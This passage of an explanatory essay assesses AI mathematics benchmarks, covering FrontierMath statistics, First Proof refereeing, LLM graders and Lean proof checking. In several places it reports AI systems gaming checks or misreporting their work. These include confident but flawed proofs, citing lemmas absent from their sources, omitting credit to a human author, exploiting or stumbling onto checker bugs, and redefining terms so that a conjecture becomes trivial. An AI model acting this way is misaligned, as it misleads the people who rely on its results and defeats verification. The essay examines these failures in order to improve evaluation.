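Comparisons between models are somewhat easier, because both take the same test and only the problems on which they differ matter. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, which means one failure against five. The evidence for Astra is strongest if Fable also failed the problem that Astra failed, because Astra then solved all four problems on which they differ. If the two models were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all four would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 12.5%. Researchers usually call a difference statistically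 significant only if this figure is below 5%, so a ten-point lead on Tier 4 can be due to chance. In 2025 GPT-5 Pro set a record on Tier 4 by a single problem, and Epoch AI noted at once that its lead was not significant.

A particular group of mathematicians chose which problems to write, and only those that had checkable answers and passed review were included, so the problems are not a random sample. The standard error therefore understates the uncertainty about whether a model would do equally well on other people's research questions.

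### One attempt or many

GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 private problems of Tier 4 twice in 2025. It solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both runs. Its single-run score was 12.5%, and its pass@2 (the share of problems solved at least once in two attempts) was 17%.

When testers have more attempts than they need, they can calculate pass@*k* from all of them. If a model has made *n* attempts at a problem and *c* were correct, then

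pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With five attempts, two of them correct, there are ten possible pairs. Three of these pairs consist of two wrong attempts, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The benchmark's pass@*k* is the average of this figure over all problems.

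GPT-5's average score on Tiers 1–3, 29% per attempt, is a poor estimate of its chance of solving any particular problem. If it had a 29% chance on every problem, it would solve practically all of them at least once in 32 attempts, since the chance of failing every attempt would be 0.71<sup>32</sup>, or about 0.00002. When Epoch AI ran it 32 times, GPT-5 solved only 46% of the problems at least once. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 percentage points to the share solved, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. GPT-5 solved some problems nearly every time and others never, either because they were too hard for it or because their answer keys were wrong.

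A pass@*k* score can make a weaker system look equal to a stronger one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 in one run. The standard GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, also scored 38%, but with ten attempts per problem. A user who doesn't know the answers would be better off with GPT-5.4 Pro.

Reporting the best of several settings can also inflate a score. OpenAI states that the scores in its table for GPT-6 Astra are the highest at any level of reasoning effort. If a model were equally good at three levels and its scores differed only by chance, the best of the three would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. On a test with 41 problems, this can easily add one problem, or 2.4 percentage points, to the score. Reporting the best score could also favour models that the company tested at more levels.

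### Budgets, harnesses and failed runs

On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit for each problem from 100,000 to 1,000,000 because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. GPT-5 had exceeded that limit on 3% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and scored 25%. Under the new limit, it never ran out of tokens and scored 29%. The affected problems can explain at most three points of this four-point gain, so some of it must come from ordinary variation between runs or from GPT-5 working differently when given more tokens.

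Epoch AI repeated its tests with the new limit only for some recent, high-scoring models. A chart that combines old and new results exaggerates progress a little, because the older models were tested with a limit one-tenth as large. The effect should be small for models that rarely reached the old limit.

Testers can also run a model at the wrong setting by accident. Epoch AI meant to test GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a bug caused the test to run at medium effort. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 27% under the old limit instead of 25%.

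Technical failures are a bigger problem for some models. Epoch AI sends problems to a company's servers, and sometimes no usable reply comes back. With Gemini 3 Pro, it retried each failed problem at least ten times before counting it as wrong. It did this for three of the 48 problems in Tier 4. The model solved nine of the 48, or 19%. If it had also solved those three, its score would have been 25%. Leaving them out gives nine out of 45, or 20%, which is probably the better estimate.

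When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 Tier 4 problems in July 2025, eight of them had network errors or timeouts. Epoch AI was short of time, so it moved these eight straight to scoring, which generally meant that they counted as wrong. Grok 4 got one problem right, for a score of 2%. That score is consistent with a model that can solve almost nothing in Tier 4, but one in six problems hadn't received a proper attempt. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI instead drew 100 problems at random from Tiers 1–3 and repeated each one until it ran without a technical failure. Such failures no longer lowered the score, but the smaller sample made the standard error larger.

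Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, raising the record from 19% to 31%. Epoch AI's staff had entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because the model kept timing out. Part of such a jump can come from the different harness. In Epoch AI's earlier tests on the website, models could search the web, which its usual harness didn't allow. Search helps with some problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a search tool in Epoch AI's 2025 collection of runs on Tiers 1–3, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a new Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

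The best-known disagreement over a FrontierMath score involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 with a score of 25%. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32%, but Epoch AI got 11% in its own test. OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and it was unclear how OpenAI got the higher ones.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and offers three possible reasons for the gap: a more powerful harness, more computation per problem, and a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 solutions. If the larger set included those 180, o3-mini would have scored 20% on it even if it had failed the other 110. The different sets therefore can't explain the drop from 20% to 11%. The most likely explanation is the longer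 reasoning time that Glazer described.

Both scores may be accurate. OpenAI's higher score reflects what the company could get out of o3-mini with its own software and a large budget, while Epoch AI's is closer to what a customer could expect. It is misleading to compare one company's high-budget score with another company's score from Epoch AI's harness. Scores on version 2 differ much less. OpenAI and Epoch AI both put Claude Fable 5 at 88% on Tier 4, and 量子位 gives 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

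### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to 量子位. The news site AI World gives 6.3% for o4-mini, or three of 48 problems. The table lists the records that followed. Its last column gives version 1 scores recalculated as if the test had contained only the 29 private problems that Epoch AI didn't repair or remove. The recalculation assumes that the models solved none of the faulty problems, so these scores are more likely to be too high than too low.

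| Date | Version | Model | Reported score | Solved | Score without faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | 10% |
| Autumn 2025 | 1 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | 21% |
| Late 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | 31% |
| January 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | 52% |
| Early 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | 62% |
| June 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | 88% |
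| September 2026 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

The reported record rose by 50 percentage points between early 2026 and June. The last column suggests that roughly half of this came from the new version and the rest from better models. The AI co-mathematician scored 48% on version 1 without a token limit, which would be 79% without the faulty problems. Progress was therefore steadier than the headlines suggested, and models were already doing well on Tier 4 before the audit. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out after Fable 5 but scored lower, with 83.0% and 73.2% in OpenAI's table.

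Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. No single model had solved every problem in one run, and Astra's own score includes one failure. Even so, Tier 4 can no longer show whether the next model is better than Astra, because that model could solve at most one more problem than Astra did.

Other tests can still separate the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scores highest on the mathematical version of the index, at 170. But it scored only 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, so saturation doesn't mean that AI can now solve most research problems.

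The audit changed FrontierMath's rankings less than its scores because wrong answer keys affect all models in much the same way. If two models can solve 80% and 60% of the problems, and 42% of the keys are wrong, they will score about 46% and 35%. The better model is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to under 12, so chance can more easily reverse the order. Reliable rankings also require equal test conditions. Even with a perfect answer key, a model with ten times the budget or a search tool can overtake a better one.

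Forecasts are more vulnerable to errors in the answer key because they usually concern absolute scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that models would reach 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. That was probably impossible on version 1, where the highest achievable score was not far above 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on that version in early 2026. Version 2 came out on 12 June, and the forecast came true, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 87%.

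## Does a correct answer show correct reasoning?

Suppose a benchmark problem is to find the largest number of regions into which a circle can be cut by joining 1,000 points on its edge with straight lines. The answer, 41,417,624,251, is almost impossible to guess, but a model can still find it without a valid argument for why it is correct.

It could begin with a program that counts the regions for small numbers of points. One to nine points give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, 99 and 163. A solver who stops after five terms will probably conclude that the number doubles each time, and submit a wrong answer with 301 digits. A solver who computes all nine can take the differences between neighbouring terms, then the differences between those, and so on:

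- 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 26, 42, 64
- 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

If the last row continues with ones forever, a formula of degree four fits the sequence, and it gives the right number for 1,000 points. But five ones don't prove that the sixth is a one, since the doubling pattern looked just as convincing after five terms and turned out to be wrong.

The proof is short. If the lines are drawn one at a time, a new line that crosses *k* earlier ones is split into *k* + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts a region in two. Each line therefore adds one region, plus one for each earlier line it crosses. There are C(*n*, 2) lines between *n* points, and every choice of four points produces exactly one crossing inside the circle, so the total is 1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4).

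This count assumes that no three lines cross at the same point, which is justified here because the question asks for the maximum and a shared crossing only reduces the number of regions. A model that makes this assumption without checking it gets the right number by luck. If the question required six evenly spaced points, the assumption would fail because the three long diagonals would meet in the centre, giving 30 regions instead of 31.

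A final-answer test gives a correct answer the same mark whether it came from a proof, an extrapolation or a lucky assumption. Mathematicians who read o3-mini's attempts at FrontierMath problems found similar shortcuts, which Ho and colleagues call "cheesing". About three quarters of the 29 attempts contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas. Only 16 attempts ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six of the 13 correct ones must also have contained hallucinations.

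The opposite also happened on a problem about partitions, where o3-mini did nearly everything right but left out a final summation. The problem's author was impressed, but the attempt received no credit. Both kinds of error come from a sample that OpenAI supplied, and o3-mini dates from early 2025, so these errors may be much more or less common in current models.

### When models had to write proofs

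In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave six reasoning models the problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad a few hours after the exam in March 2025, so the solutions were very unlikely to be in the training data. The olympiad requires full proofs. Experts graded the models' proofs, and no model scored above 5%. One of the six was o1-pro, a more powerful version of o1. The o1 model had averaged 74% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the olympiad that asks only for final answers.

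The gap narrowed quickly. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The two results show that weak proofs were not a lasting limit of language models, at least on olympiad problems. They don't measure the progress of any one system, because the exams and models were different.

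*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) compared answers and proofs on the same research-level mathematics questions. The private benchmark has 77 problems, each of which requires a proof. Many also have follow-up questions with a definite answer that a program can mark. Problem authors may test a draft on GPT-5.5, but whether the model solves it does not affect whether the problem is accepted, so the benchmark is not restricted to problems that a particular model failed.

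Models can use Python, algebra software and web search, and can generate up to 300,000 tokens on the main question. The problem's author then grades the proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), without knowing which model wrote it. GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions to 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%.

On the 45 problems that had both kinds of grade, GPT-5.4 scored 75% for its final answers. This is hard to compare directly with 49%, because the two figures cover different sets of problems and the follow-up questions allow partial credit. The correlation of 0.51 between answer scores and proof grades is more informative. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together, and 0 that they are unrelated. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that final answers are a useful proxy for ability but that human grading adds essential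 detail.

One problem asks for a closed formula that counts certain three-edge graphs for every *g*. Its follow-up questions ask for the count when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000. Of the two models that made real progress, one found a closed formula and got full marks. The other stopped at a formula with a sum of *g* terms and got 2 out of 3. Either formula gives all three numbers, so the follow-up questions alone could not have distinguished the two solutions.

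### How much does a guessproof answer prove?

Defenders of final-answer tests can argue that if an answer is hard enough to guess, getting it right makes correct reasoning very likely, even when nobody reads the solution. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts reach the right answer through correct reasoning, and each of the other 60 has a 1% chance of guessing it. The guesses will add 0.6 right answers on average, so over 98% of the right answers will come from correct reasoning.

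The calculation changes if flawed attempts can succeed through shortcuts. If one in five of the 60 extrapolates a pattern that happens to be true, or makes a harmless assumption, they add 12 right answers, and the share of right answers based on correct reasoning falls to 77%. The share depends on how often problems have such shortcuts and how often models take them. For o3-mini, this second calculation is closer to what its readers found.

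So the reply is largely right about averages. A model that correctly answers 90% of a set of guessproof problems must be doing a great deal of correct mathematics, and GPT-5.4 came first in IMProofBench on both answers and proofs. The reply is much weaker for a single result, because mathematicians build on each other's theorems and an unproved pattern can fail at the next case. Finding a true formula by experiment is an achievement, and mathematicians often start that way, but they then have to prove it.

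### First Proof

First Proof tests only proofs. Its problems came up in mathematicians' own research, and those mathematicians have already solved them with short proofs they have not yet published. The organisers therefore know that each problem is solvable, and the models cannot have read the solution. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the first ten problems, describes proving a well-posed statement as the last and best-specified stage of research. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a question or invent new concepts.

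The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. Eleven mathematicians published ten problems that they had solved in proofs of at most five pages, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week before releasing them. Anyone could take part with any system. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own tests, but only two were correct. OpenAI used an unreleased model and at first thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct, then six. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one.

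Nobody can turn these claims into a score, because the organisers didn't grade the solutions or check how much people had helped. They also didn't run the systems, so they had no comparable costs. OpenAI acknowledges that for some problems people picked the best of several attempts to present, which hides the work of telling good proofs from bad ones.

#### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with known proofs of up to eight pages. Before the test, the authors had tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of them. As with FrontierMath, this selection makes the set harder for models of that generation.

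The organisers tested four systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt, and the other three were harnesses from universities. ProofCouncil, from the team behind IMProofBench, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness were both built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and a single attempt at each problem, with no human input and no token limit. Only publicly available models could take part. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* points out that this excluded Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos.

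Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June. Two or three of them reviewed each solution, which they received under a random animal name. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. To choose between minor and major revisions, a referee had to consider whether a mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

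| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that shares nine authors with the UCLA team, warns that this combined result is not a 70% score for any one system. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems. It might well have reached seven, but a server error at OpenAI prevented it from submitting a solution to Problem 6, which its base model solved. Momus also had technical faults, and its single pass probably understates its ability.

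The expensive harnesses improved results less than one might expect. UCLA's cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the others did not. One of them, Problem 5, concerns an equation for a randomly disturbed quantity. ProofCouncil's proof differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

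Problem 3 shows the gap between answer and proof particularly well. A weight of 1 kg is divided among any number of parcels, and you keep each parcel independently with probability *p*, so on average you keep *p* kg. The task is to find every *p* for which the chance of keeping at least *p* kg is at least *p*, however the weight is divided. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal parcels, you would have to keep at least two, and the chance of that is only 35.2%.

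Experts suspect that the property holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but nobody has proved it. The human solution covers only values up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both produced purported proofs for the whole range, but they relied on two lemmas that don't appear in the cited sources. The referees rejected both solutions. They found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, and a slightly weaker version of the corresponding lemma in ChatGPT's solution would settle an open conjecture.

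ProofCouncil proved the property only for values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and for the family 2/*k* with *k* at least 6, which seems to be new. It also ruled out all other values above 1/3 except 1. Its solution passed without answering the whole question. A program that graded against the experts' conjecture would have marked the two rejected solutions correct and the accepted one incomplete.

Four other problems were essentially yes-or-no questions, and at least twelve submissions argued for the right answer, but only eight passed. Guessing explains some of this difference, since a random guess would be right half the time. According to the referees' reports, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro argued for the correct conclusion on Problem 5 but cited a theorem as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (any exceptions have probability zero). This error skipped the main difficulty, and the editors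 thought a non-expert would have trouble finding it. On Problem 4, the model attributed a theorem to an earlier paper, but that theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove.

#### The third batch

The third batch, in October 2026, had ten problems, each with a known proof of at most 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems: GPT-6 Astra on its own; Anthropic's harness Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5; a new version of ProofCouncil, now based mainly on Astra; MerLean, another academic harness built on OpenAI models; and Humanize, a harness around the open-weight model Kimi K3. Each system again had 24 hours without human help, and thirty reviewers graded the anonymous solutions.

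First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems for $1,888 and Astra had solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize's submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. The reviewers generally considered Humanize weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025.

According to the announcement, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each improved by two problems. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if Problem 6 in the second batch counts as solved, because the published verdicts include only six passes. Either way, ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. If they were a random sample, solving nine would be compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. The fall in price is clearer. Single queries to OpenAI's best public model solved at least as many problems as in June, at less than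 a third of the cost. ProofCouncil's two additional solutions cost another $1,852.

The third batch also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof. The chart on First Proof's results page shows average scores from above 0.6 to −0.6 or below. Suppose, for simplicity, that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. Submitting a proof then raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. Under the usual rule, a wrong proof loses no points, so a system that wants the highest score should always submit something.

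Siege left some problems unanswered. On this simplified scale, a system with five correct proofs and five blanks would score 5, while one with seven correct proofs and three wrong ones would score 4. Someone who can check proofs quickly may still prefer the second system, but someone who has to find a subtle gap in a 12-page argument may prefer the first. Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost never declined to answer, even on open problems, although users strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing but wrong proof.

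Reviewers judged correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. In the second batch, "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical error or a correct proof with poor citations. Three systems proved a variant of a theorem about Möbius bands by following a recent paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. ProofCouncil reused his terms and even his labels without citing him. Both referees flagged this, and the editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately. ProofCouncil's solution still passed because the rules did not allow poor citations to lower a correct solution's grade below "minor revisions".

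By October, only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven for ProofCouncil. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Neither problem makes a theorem false, but missing citations make it harder to see what is new, and bad writing makes errors harder to find. The citation and exposition scores therefore also affect how much a reader can trust the correctness score.

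### How reliable are the referees?

Experts agree fairly well on whether a proof succeeds. In a small test by Schmitt and colleagues, several judges graded the same IMProofBench solutions and agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time. They agreed less on whether a solution was insightful or useful.

First Proof's referees mostly differed by one grade. For example, one judged ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions. That disagreement did not change the number of passes, but the boundary between minor and major revisions does affect it. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits ProofCouncil with six or seven correct solutions and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five, because some fell close to that boundary. A difference of one problem between two systems may therefore reflect a referee's judgment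 about how easily a gap can be repaired.

Errors that every referee misses are harder to measure. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail but rushed through the difficult ones, sometimes writing that "standard arguments" were enough. Schmitt and colleagues saw the same pattern. A typical flawed solution contained a single false claim or additional assumption that made the problem much easier, and the model presented it with confidence. Different models sometimes made the same false step independently, so a user who compared their solutions could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

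Even a correct proof can be hard to check. One referee rated UCLA's solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless but found its technical arguments so entangled and unmotivated that it was quite difficult to check line by line. According to Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, called the difficulty of checking the solutions a main finding of the second batch. The referees had two days, while review at a mathematics journal usually takes six months or more. They knew the field and in most cases could compare the solutions with a correct proof, but they may still have missed some subtle errors.

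### Can language models do the grading?

Thirty experts can't read every proof that models produce, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade them. The models' error rates depend on the kind of proof and on the instructions. In the Ramanujan Challenge, three models working without special aids disagreed with the experts on about a third of their verdicts. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports a better result for simpler mathematics. A model compared AI proofs with those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid and flagged 29 errors. Two of the study's authors, both with mathematical training, upheld 26.

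In all three false alarms, about 10% of the total, the model treated the absence of cube numbers as a gap because Heath's proofs also covered them, although the statements were only about squares. A grader with a reference solution can therefore penalise a correct proof for being shorter or taking a different approach. The 10% figure does not include errors that the model failed to flag, which matter more to someone who wants to rely on a proof.

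To measure both kinds of mistake, researchers need proofs that experts have already judged. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems. Its first method has a model judge each solution 15 times and rejects the solution if the share of negative verdicts reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more invalid proofs but rejects more valid ones. In a second method, one model proposes specific errors and another decides whether they are substantial. For this method, the study treated GPT-6 Astra's verdicts as correct, so it would not count a mistake that GPT-6 Astra also made.

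*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a similar test from the referee reports on the second batch. The test excludes the system with the most errors and every solution on which the referees disagreed. These exclusions give clean labels but also remove the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest for a model to grade, so success on the test would overstate how well a model could replace the referees.

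Repeated grading can make acceptance very strict. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes the training of a model for olympiad problems. The same model that writes a proof also checks it 64 times, and it accepts the proof only if at least 60 checks return a usable score and all of those scores are positive. If the checks were independent, a flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing each one would pass all 64 only about once in 850 cases. The rule would also reject many good proofs, because one with a 1% chance of failing each check would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

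But the checks aren't independent. If the model wrongly treats a lemma as well known when it writes the proof, it may do the same in all 64 checks. Graders from other companies help when they make different mistakes, but Schmitt and colleagues observed different models taking the same false shortcut, which suggests that this help is limited. A proof assistant doesn't make these mistakes, but someone first has to turn the proof into code.

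Reported results therefore need a note on who graded them. The harness described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) also solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch, by its developers' count. The developers compared the statements the harness presented as proved with the known results and with summaries of the referees' reports. They recorded whether the conclusions agreed and whether they depended on citations the harness could not check. ProofCouncil's nine solutions had to convince experts who read the proofs, which is a harder test.

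## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Human referees can miss a false lemma in a long proof, and a language model can miss it in 64 consecutive checks. If the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from a short list of axioms, unless the proof exploits a bug in the checking software. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended mathematical claim.

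In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99% sure the proof was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Because the referees could not settle the question, Hales organised a formal proof, checked by computer, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. It took about 20 years of human labour, as Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

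Language models now do most of this translation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can check their own results.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

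```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `A` and `B` stand for any two propositions, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". So the theorem is that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold.

The second line is the proof term. Lean treats a proposition as a type, like "integer" or "text" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of A ∧ B is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the left side into a proof of the right side. This proof is a function that takes a pair, names its parts *a* and *b*, and returns them in the opposite order.

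The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the type of this term and compares it with the statement. Since *b* proves B and *a* proves A, the pair ⟨*b*, *a*⟩ has the type B ∧ A. The whole function therefore has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A, which is the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the function returned ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ instead, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof. The check does not depend on what A and B mean.

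Writing such terms by hand is impractical for longer proofs, so Lean also has tactics, which are commands that build the term automatically. With tactics, the theorem about the sum of the first *n* odd numbers needs only a few lines:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
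```

This is the proof that a referee would accept, except that it starts at *n* = 0, where `simp` reduces both sides to zero. In the induction step, `rw` splits off the last odd number and replaces the rest of the sum with *n*², by the induction hypothesis `ih`. Then `ring` does the remaining algebra. The rule for splitting the sum comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which according to Hales contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

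The elaborator, a large part of Lean, turns these commands into a proof term, and the kernel checks the result. If a bug in `ring` produced a false step, the kernel would reject the term. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, and considers it a natural fit for AI. The kernel applies the same rules whether the term comes from a mathematician, a tactic or an unreliable language model.

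### What people still have to trust

Every Lean proof rests on axioms, and most of modern mathematics needs only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, these allow a mathematician to treat two propositions as equal if each implies the other, to treat equivalent objects as one (as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4), and to pick an element from any nonempty collection. But an author can add further axioms, including the theorem itself, or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean can list all the axioms behind a theorem, and the list shows both added axioms and any use of `sorry`.

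The axioms and rules must also be free of contradictions, because a contradiction can be used to prove any statement. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates a version of the type theory behind Lean into ordinary set theory with additional, very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, where few mathematicians expect one.

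Bugs in the kernel are a more practical worry. A single bug that lets through a proof of 0 = 1 could be used to "prove" any conjecture. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few such bugs for many years, but that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, in the Lean kernel and in other checkers. The news aggregator Mereja reports in *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* that one such bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple sequence of numbers.

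Lean's developers therefore recommend exporting important proofs and checking them with several programs by different authors, hoping that the programs don't share the same bugs. This doesn't help if Lean's logic has a flaw, since all the programs apply the same logic. To address this, Joachim Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes set theory, as most mathematicians do.

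The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are meant to mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution makes sense even though Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, because a model that tries thousands of approaches until the checker accepts one may hit on a bug by accident.

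For such proofs the manual recommends Comparator, a program from the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom use it for FrontierMath Erdős. Comparator receives a trusted copy of the conjecture and an untrusted submission. The submission must prove exactly the same statement, and every definition the statement depends on must also match. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime number" to make the conjecture trivial. The proof may use only the three standard axioms. Comparator then replays the entire proof through the kernel in an isolated environment that the model cannot reach, so any changes the model made to its own copy of Lean have no effect. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

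Rejection is much weaker evidence than acceptance. A model may have a correct argument and fail to turn it into code, often because Mathlib lacks a standard theorem the argument relies on. The model must then prove that theorem too, which can take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

### When the formal statement is too easy

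Comparator needs a trusted statement to compare with, and mistakes in writing one are easy to miss. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. A benchmark that also accepts disproofs could credit a model with resolving Fermat's Last Theorem for giving this counterexample.

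Other mistakes make a hard conjecture trivially true. The twin prime conjecture, which is still open in ordinary mathematics textbooks, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalizes it like this:

```
theorem twins (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4
```

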